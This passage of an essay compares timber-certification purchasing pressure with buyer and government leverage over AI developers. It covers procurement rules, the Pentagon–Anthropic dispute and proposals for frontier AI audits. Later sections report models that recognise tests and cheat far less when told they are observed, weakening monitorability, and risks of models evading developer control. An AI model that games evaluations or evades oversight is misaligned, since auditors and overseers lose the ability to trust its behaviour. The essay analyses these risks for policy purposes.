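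If all the large clouds removed the model together, customers could keep using it only by buying directly from the developer. If half of the spending moved to direct purchases, the developer would lose $150 million of its $300 million, while the cloud would lose only $30 million. As with the British DIY chains, a rule that competitors share costs each of them less and is harder for suppliers to resist.

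Even if all three clouds refused a model, its developer would keep its direct customers. When the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic restored the model on its own services the next day and promised to restore it on the three clouds as quickly as possible. The harm to a developer would depend on how much of its business comes through the clouds and how many of those customers would sign a new contract with it directly.

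The three clouds compete with the developers they list, so a joint refusal could well lead to a cartel investigation, like the one Brazil's soy traders faced, unless an independent body wrote the standard and any developer could qualify by meeting it.

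## Governments as buyers of timber and of AI

A government can set conditions for its suppliers without coordinating with competitors, so it avoids the cartel problem that three cloud providers would face if they acted together. It is often a very large customer too, since public bodies in rich countries typically spend more than a tenth of national income on goods and services. But officials are less free than a retailer's staff to choose their suppliers.

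B&Q could decide by itself to accept only FSC certificates, but a public body generally has to publish its requirements, treat all bidders equally and be ready to defend its choice in court. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, list transparency, non-discrimination and clear liability among the strict requirements on public buyers of computer systems. Such rules protect taxpayers from favouritism, but they also make it hard to insist on one private organisation's certificate when a competitor's may prove the same thing. An election can also reverse a purchasing policy before suppliers have adapted to it.

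### Austria's label law

Trade rules limit what a government can demand. In 1992, for example, Austria passed a law requiring labels on tropical timber but not on timber from its own forests, so exporting countries could call it discrimination. Austria dropped the law after Malaysia and Indonesia objected, though no trade tribunal ever ruled on it.

Supporters of private certification hoped to avoid such disputes. According to Bass and colleagues, they also expected to escape government departments' old-fashioned ideas about forestry.

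A purchasing policy is legally safer than a law like Austria's, which applied to everyone selling tropical timber there. The main world trade agreement bars countries from favouring domestic products, but it exempts goods that governments buy for their own use. A separate agreement on public purchasing binds only its signatories, which did not include Malaysia or Indonesia. A European ministry could therefore ask for certified wood in its own offices with little fear of a trade dispute, though it still had to obey EU tendering law.

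### Britain's timber policy

In 2000 British ministers told central departments to seek timber from legal and sustainable sources. In 2001, when WWF's buyer group celebrated its tenth anniversary, TTJ reported a letter from the prime minister, Tony Blair, that restated the commitment and gave FSC certification as an example of what would count. The commitment required departments only "actively to seek" such timber, so it was more like Home Depot's preference than B&Q's rule.

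A WWF study found that British central and local government were failing to carry out the policy, and the environment minister, Michael Meacher, agreed. In 2002 Greenpeace embarrassed the government by showing that builders were fitting sapele, an African hardwood, in the Cabinet Office's building.

Officials then had to decide which certificates were good enough. They could not ask only for FSC, because European law obliged them to describe what they wanted and accept anything equivalent. So they wrote criteria for legal and sustainable timber and assessed the schemes against them. In their first review, in 2004, they judged that five schemes adequately proved legality but that only FSC and a Canadian national standard also proved sustainability. PEFC changed its rules, and officials accepted it the next year. A supplier with no certificate could offer other evidence, which officials judged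 case by case. From 2009 departments could no longer treat the policy as a preference and had to buy timber that was legal and sustainable, or that carried a licence under an EU agreement with the producing country.

The review gave PEFC a reason to improve, which a retailer that accepted only FSC would not have done. But once both schemes qualified, a forest owner could satisfy the British government with either, so meeting FSC's stricter rules brought no extra benefit. This was clearest for social questions, such as the rights of indigenous peoples. Until 2010 officials left most of these out of the criteria because they believed European law allowed only requirements related to the timber itself.

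### Bristol City Council

A local authority such as Bristol City Council has to follow similar tendering rules with far less money. Suppose the council uses 500 cubic metres of wood a year for housing repairs, doors and park benches. B&Q's trade of over 3 million cubic metres would be more than 6,000 times as large. Suppose also that a merchant makes 1 percent of its £10 million sales to the council, at a profit margin of 10 percent. It would lose at most £10,000 of profit by refusing the council's terms, or £2,000 if it could sell the same wood elsewhere at a 2 percent discount.

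Bass and colleagues found that committed buyers outside the DIY chains usually bought too little to put much pressure on suppliers. Like Railtrack, a council also buys much of its wood through contractors, so it has to persuade them first. The council can buy certified wood easily once someone else has persuaded merchants to stock it.

### American federal rules for buying AI

The United States government, at the other extreme, is one of the world's largest buyers of software. Its rules for AI also show how quickly politics can change a purchasing policy. The White House budget office issued rules for buying AI in the autumn of 2024 under President Biden and replaced them in April 2025 under President Trump.

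| Document | Main requirements | If nobody meets them |
|---|---|---|
| Budget office memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and keep people in charge | The agency must stop using the system unless it grants a waiver |
| Budget office memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025) | Contracts must let the agency keep testing the system, make it practical to change supplier, and stop the vendor training commercial models on non-public government data without consent | The agency can use its rights under the contract |
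| Executive Order 14319 (July 2025) | Language models must be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral | The agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model |
| Budget office memorandum M-26-04 (December 2025) | Vendors must supply a usage policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad output | The agency lacks what it needs to approve the purchase |

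High-impact AI is, roughly, AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The duties in M-25-21 fall on the agency, but the agency needs the vendor's help to carry out most of them, so they become conditions of sale.

The executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", affects vendors more directly. The December memorandum explained how to apply it and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. If a vendor breaks the order's principles, the agency first gives it a reasonable time to correct the problem. If the vendor doesn't, the agency can charge it for removing the model. This penalty is unusual, and could be expensive for a vendor whose model runs inside many other systems.

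The order lets vendors show that they are open about any ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a company gives its model. Vendors do not normally have to disclose the model's weights, which protects trade secrets, but a system prompt is weak evidence of what a model will do. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found that stating values explicitly reduced unsafe answers in some studies, while in others models did not reliably follow the values they had been given. Companies can also rewrite a prompt at short notice, so the version an agency read before signing may be out of date within weeks. Neumann and colleagues warn that rules based on prompts can create a "false sense of control".

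None of these four documents requires a vendor to get independent certification of how its model behaves. But FedRAMP, the cloud security programme, uses outside assessors, so federal purchasing law does not prevent such audits.

In 2026 the federal government also sought to limit which uses of AI its vendors may forbid. In January the Defense Department ordered its staff to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. In March the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for agencies across the government, proposed a similar clause for civilian purchases.

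### Amsterdam's clauses and IEEE 3119

Amsterdam wrote standard contract terms for buying algorithms. Under these terms, a supplier must explain how its system reaches decisions and let the city have it examined. A group supported by the European Commission later turned them into model clauses that public buyers throughout the EU can choose to use, with a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. A vendor that has accepted the clauses for one city can accept them for the next with little extra work. But a large AI developer can refuse them, because it does not need any one city's business.

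The American engineering association IEEE published a standard for buyers, IEEE 3119-2025. It sets out steps for a public body to define the problem, evaluate the vendor, evaluate the product, negotiate the contract and monitor it afterwards. It is therefore closer to a management-system standard than to a performance standard.

Such a process can add precision. Abbasi and colleagues, writing from Finland, describe how a buyer can turn a principle into a requirement and then into a clause. A city that wants human oversight of a system for handling residents' cases could require the system to let staff override every recommendation and to record both the recommendation and the final decision. The city could then test these features with its own staff before accepting the system. Abbasi and colleagues' proposal is conceptual, and they leave testing it in practice to later work.

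### What vendors tell public buyers

American local governments have little power as small buyers, so they have acted together. The GovAI Coalition, which began in 2023, has more than 600 public-sector members. It wrote the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance and management. Hundreds of vendors have used the form, and vendors must submit one to join the coalition. Vendors fill it in themselves, and the coalition mainly checks it for completeness rather than accuracy.

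Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored each form separately on a three-point scale, then settled their disagreements. They scored only how much the vendor disclosed, because they could not check its accuracy.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. But 22 got the lowest score for describing their training data. One wrote that its data were "collected with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. More than half of the forms gave no performance results. Most of these forms named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no figure. None of the figures that vendors did give came from a public dataset that a buyer could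 use to compare products. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which means little to a reader who does not know what the test contained.

Some vendors answered the question about performance with business benefits, including a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time. Others promised to "revolutionize government operations". The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, so a customer may first encounter a product through its form, and one vendor said it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs".

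This is reasonable when nobody checks the answers. Suppose one vendor tests its chatbot on 1,000 difficult questions from several cities, gets 88 percent right and describes the test in full. A competitor uses 50 easy questions, gets 97 percent right and reports only the percentage. An official comparing the two forms is likely to prefer the competitor. Next time, the first vendor would do better to leave out the description or the figure. An auditor who required both vendors to use the same test would remove the advantage of disclosing less. B&Q faced a similar problem with claims about its timber in 1991.

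Vendors also had more respectable reasons to be vague. They expected that competitors could use public records laws to obtain anything they told a government, and some regarded their methods as their main commercial advantage. Many had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data had gone into it, so a city's questions may never reach the company that made the model.

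Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is useful for starting a conversation. An official who reads that a vendor manages bias through "mandatory human review" can ask who does the reviewing. But they advise the coalition to base its planned quality certification on audits, trials and tests as well as the forms. The forms and most of the interviewees came from the coalition's own circle, whose vendors had at least agreed to answer, so disclosure by other vendors may well be worse.

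### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The buyers discussed so far wanted their suppliers to accept more conditions, but in 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its purchasing power to make an AI developer drop some conditions.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

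In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave it three days to drop them, or he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created to deal with sabotage by hostile powers. He also mentioned the opposite course, using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

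Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave some agencies up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

The department's basic argument was that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier's terms of service, should decide how the armed forces use a weapon or a tool. It said that Anthropic had suggested at a December meeting that officials could phone to ask for an exception, and that this would be little use during an operation. It also argued that it could not trust a hostile company to keep its models free of hidden faults. Thayer (2026), who had filed a court brief for the department, supports it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a supplier of critical AI creates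 uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic replied that it was not trying to direct military operations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted different terms.

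That offer matters because few people disputed that the department could take its business elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, so he could replace it, as Homebase could replace the Finnish sawmills. But Homebase could not forbid other companies to buy Finnish wood. Anthropic's contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, but the company told a court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Most of the pressure therefore came from the government's power over other buyers.

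The company went to court in both California and Washington, with conflicting results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business with it. The judge accepted that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, but not that it feared sabotage, partly because a senior official had told Amodei in writing, the day after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government had also later discussed using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

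The Washington case concerned a different law on supply chain risks. On 25 September the appeals court there ruled for the department by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered part of the contract (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This fear seems hard to reconcile with the California court's finding that Anthropic could not change a model once the department had it. But Anthropic trains each new version, so the department would have to rely on its own tests to detect a change.

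Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, Constantin reported in October (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

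For now the department can keep Claude out of its systems and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic kept its two restrictions on the department's use of Claude but lost the department as a customer. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers within weeks.

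## Whether purchasing pressure could reach the main risks of advanced AI

The Defense Department used its contract to try to remove two limits on how it could use a developer's model. Other buyers could use their contracts to add limits, but most worry about leaked data and wrong answers, which are minor compared with the disasters that legislators have begun to plan for. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by giving expert help with a biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

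### The case for relying on buyers

Some leading AI developers get much of their revenue from business customers, many of whom buy through three cloud platforms that can already block a model automatically. Microsoft asks its AI suppliers for an outside assessment or a certificate. In some ways, AI buyers are starting from a better position than buyers in 1991, who had to wait for someone to invent forest certification.

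Buyers could also ask for more than ISO/IEC 42001. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors get deep access to a developer's confidential information, check its safety claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

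The proposal has four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. The best existing work reaches only the first level. This includes a review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon, and say the top two are not yet feasible.

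Buyers might come to prefer audited models because an audit saves each buyer from having to investigate the developer itself, much as SOC 2 reports did. An audit could also protect buyers in court. The law has not settled how careful a company must be when it uses AI, so a hospital sued over a model's mistake would benefit from showing that it had chosen an audited one.

Insurers could also give buyers a financial reason to choose audited models. Suppose a hospital would pay $1 million a year to insure its use of an unaudited model and $700,000 for an audited one. It could then pay up to $300,000 a year more for the audited model without being worse off. Timber retailers rarely had such a reason to pay suppliers more for certified timber.

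Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that test, audit or insure AI and would gain from demand for these services. But Brundage and colleagues do not think the market will be enough. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not concentrate on business customers or even on releasing models, and others may gain by cutting corners. Governments could require audits for the AI they buy, especially in health and defence, but not every developer sells to them, so the paper treats government procurement as a starting point. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help mainly with losses from using AI, and less with the much more uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

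### Harm to people who are not customers

A bank that uses a model for paperwork would lose nothing directly if a criminal used the same model to develop a weapon, so it has little reason to pay for safeguards against such misuse. However, B&Q also lost nothing directly when loggers cleared a forest, and protesters still gave it a reason to care.

AI safety campaigners may have chosen to target governments rather than buyers. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new campaign, Team Human, that wants countries to agree to develop AI more slowly. Only governments could sign such an agreement. Forest campaigners turned to retailers partly because they were tired of waiting for governments to agree on protecting forests.

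A campaign modelled on the protests at B&Q would pick a well-known bank or supermarket and ask which models it uses and who has checked them. The company might well struggle to answer, as B&Q did when people asked where its wood came from. Embarrassment can also affect companies that sell other developers' models. Microsoft held back Grok 4 for more than two months around the time of the scandal over Grok's praise of Hitler.

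Campaigners would find it harder to blame AI buyers than timber retailers, though. A shop selling mahogany from a badly logged forest was paying for the damage. A bank's chatbot may hurt nobody, so campaigners would have to blame the bank for supporting a developer whose model someone else might misuse. Timber campaigners could also show people photographs of cleared forest, while AI campaigners would have much less to show when warning of a catastrophe that has not happened.

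### Suppliers that are hard to replace

It is hard to ignore a supplier whose product can do something that matters to national security. Even the American government gave some agencies up to six months to stop using Anthropic's products. During that period Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was good at finding weaknesses in computer defences. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary then became more involved in work related to Mythos.

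Most companies need less from a model than that, and can choose between several developers. But a threat to leave is credible only if another developer meets the buyer's condition, as with Homebase and its Finnish suppliers.

Having few suppliers also makes auditing easier, because auditors would examine a handful of companies instead of thousands of forests. If two or three leading developers passed a demanding audit, buyers could require it without giving up much quality.

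### The cost of an audit and the cost of a delay

The inequality for a supplier's decision, q × R × (p + min(m, d)) > C, helps show what buyers could achieve. As before, q is the share of revenue R that comes from buyers who demand a certificate, p is any premium, m is the profit margin, d is the discount needed to sell elsewhere, and C is the cost of complying.

A sawmill that loses a customer can sell the boards to someone else. An AI developer can copy its model without limit, so losing a customer frees only computing capacity. This costs the developer little if other customers are waiting for that capacity; otherwise, it loses its whole margin on the sale.

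Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has revenue of $10 billion a year and a margin of 40 percent. Customers who provide 40 percent of that revenue demand a safety certificate but won't pay extra for it. If the developer could replace them with customers who pay 5 percent less, refusing to get certified would cost it 0.4 × $10 billion × 5% = $200 million a year. If it couldn't replace them, refusing would cost it 0.4 × $10 billion × 40% = $1.6 billion a year.

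One certificate requires only an audit, which costs $20 million including staff time. Another also requires the developer to delay a new model for three months while it deals with a dangerous ability. The model would bring in an extra $4 billion a year in revenue, $1.6 billion of it profit, so the delay costs $400 million in profit.

| What the certificate requires | Cost | Other customers waiting ($200 million at stake) | Nobody waiting ($1.6 billion at stake) |
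|---|---|---|---|
| An audit | $20 million | Comply | Comply |
| An audit and a three-month delay | $420 million | Refuse | Comply |

With other customers waiting, the developer would accept the delay only if it had to offer them a discount of more than 10.5 percent.

These buyers could easily get the developer to pay for an audit, but getting it to delay a release would be much harder. The example probably understates the difficulty because it leaves out customers who would switch to a competitor that released its own model first. The buyers might not want the delay either. DIY chains weren't eager for badly logged timber, but many companies want the most capable model as soon as they can get it, and much of the danger comes from its capability.

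### Certifying a model that may recognise the test

A forest usually changes little between audits, but AI developers change their models and the surrounding software so often that, according to Brundage and colleagues, an audit's conclusions may be misleading within days or weeks.

Models are also becoming harder to oversee. Developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Drawing on its tests of models before release, the British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

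A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would for a customer. Anthropic looked for this in its own automated audits, using tools that partly reveal a model's internal states. Its reviewers found signs in 43 percent of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice, compared with 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

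*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested whether models cheat less on a task when told they are being tested. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it.

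If a certificate allowed cheating in at most 10 percent of attempts, Fable 5.2 would pass the announced test and fail the other. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task, and peralice tried only the most "telling" of the prompt changes from an earlier post, so the effect's size may not be typical. The result still shows why a buyer should not treat a good test score as a guarantee.

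Auditors can rely less on the model's behaviour if they examine its developer. A model cannot easily affect whether the developer keeps the weights secure, for example, or whether a safety team can stop a release. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover whole organisations. They also propose that each certificate name the model version and safety settings it covers, and that it lapse or be reviewed when something important changes. A buyer's purchasing software could check whether the certificate was still valid, as Microsoft's does.

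The auditors' independence may be a harder problem. In other industries, rules commonly treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's fees. An audit firm whose only clients were six frontier developers, all paying the same amount, would get almost 17 percent of its fees from each.

### Customers who use other models

A company that dislikes the price or conditions of a certified model could instead run an open-weight model or buy from a foreign developer that nobody has audited. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to models whose weights are not public, and say that only part of it applies to open-weight models. They name China as the main example of a country that produces a lot of frontier AI but has little independent assessment.

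Most businesses would probably accept certification if it cost them little. Switching to an open-weight model takes work, and the model is often less capable and might cost more to insure. So switching might not reduce demand for certificates much.

Gaps in coverage could undermine AI safety certification more than they undermine wood certification. The damage from careless logging depends roughly on how much wood careless loggers sell, so a scheme that covers most of the wood can prevent most of the damage. With AI, one user could cause a disaster, and someone planning an attack is the customer least likely to ask for a certificate. If the leading models refuse to help, they can try whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. Anthropic itself said that less capable models, including a Chinese one, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

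Buyers' conditions would do more to reduce dangers that begin inside a certified company, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a disaster in this way. If certification halved the chance at four of them and the fifth refused to take part, the combined risk would still fall from about 5 percent to about 3 percent a year, which would be a worthwhile reduction.

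### Models that nobody buys

Developers can use a new model inside the company for research or programming before they sell it, and may never sell it. If the model evades their control or somebody steals it before any sale, a condition of sale would not apply, because no customer has bought the model.

Customers could, however, make their condition apply to everything the company does. In Villoria and colleagues' model of the soy trade, a company-wide rule like this saved far more forest than one would expect from Europe's small share of purchases. Similarly, a bank could refuse to buy a developer's released model unless the developer let auditors examine its internal ones.

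But a developer might value its internal models more than any bank's contract, especially if those models speed up its research. The bank would also depend on the auditors to find models the developer had not mentioned. Even a condition covering the whole company cannot influence a developer with no customers.

### What the law could add

Developers can easily skip voluntary checks. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic had released without giving it to the institute. A law could require checks of every developer at once, so a careful company would not lose business to one that refused them. It could also apply to models that developers use only internally.

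The American government has begun with promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

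The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

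The companies are therefore hiring auditors a month before their own standards are due. B&Q and the other members of the 1995 Group also made their promise before they had a standard, but an outside body eventually supplied one.

Illinois has gone further than the accord. From 2028, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations must have an independent audit every year. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the audit fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version.

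The Act also requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades their oversight. They must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. No buyer's requirement described above is as demanding.

However, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has written a safety framework with the required contents and is following it. The developer chooses its own thresholds for danger, so two companies with very different rules about what they would release could both pass, as they could under a management-system standard.

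The fines are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so customers cannot sue under it.

Buyers could offset some of these weaknesses. In the invented example, losing the customers who demanded a certificate cost the developer at least $200 million, more than 60 times the highest fine. The law would require developers to produce a report, and buyers could refuse to buy from those whose reports were bad. DLA Piper says it is not yet clear whether the published reports will affect companies that sell products built on the models.

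Governments can also act much more forcefully than buyers. In June, for example, the American government imposed export controls that took Fable 5 off the market. But buyers can build on a government's standards only if they can read them. In August the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others reviewed a framework for evaluating models, which the White House declined to publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" (Fortune, 2026).

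### What a buyer could ask for today

A large customer does not have to wait for the Illinois audits in 2028. When it next renews a contract, it could ask the developer for:

- the name of its external auditor, what the audit covers, and a date for the report
- an audit that includes models the company uses only internally
- a list of the outside bodies that tested this version of the model before release, with a summary of what they found
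- evidence of how differently the model behaves when it recognises a test
- notice of any major change to the model or its safeguards, and a right to end the contract without penalty if the audit lapses
- proof of insurance for harm the model causes, including harm to people who are not customers

The first request is the easiest, since six leading developers have already promised to hire an auditor and only the scope and date remain to be settled. The fourth is the hardest, because researchers are still working out how to measure the effect. Unless the buyer had a second supplier ready, the developer could safely ignore the whole list.

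A small company will probably get a standard contract and no answers. It would do better to join other buyers in supporting a published standard with a common deadline, as the members of the 1995 Group did.
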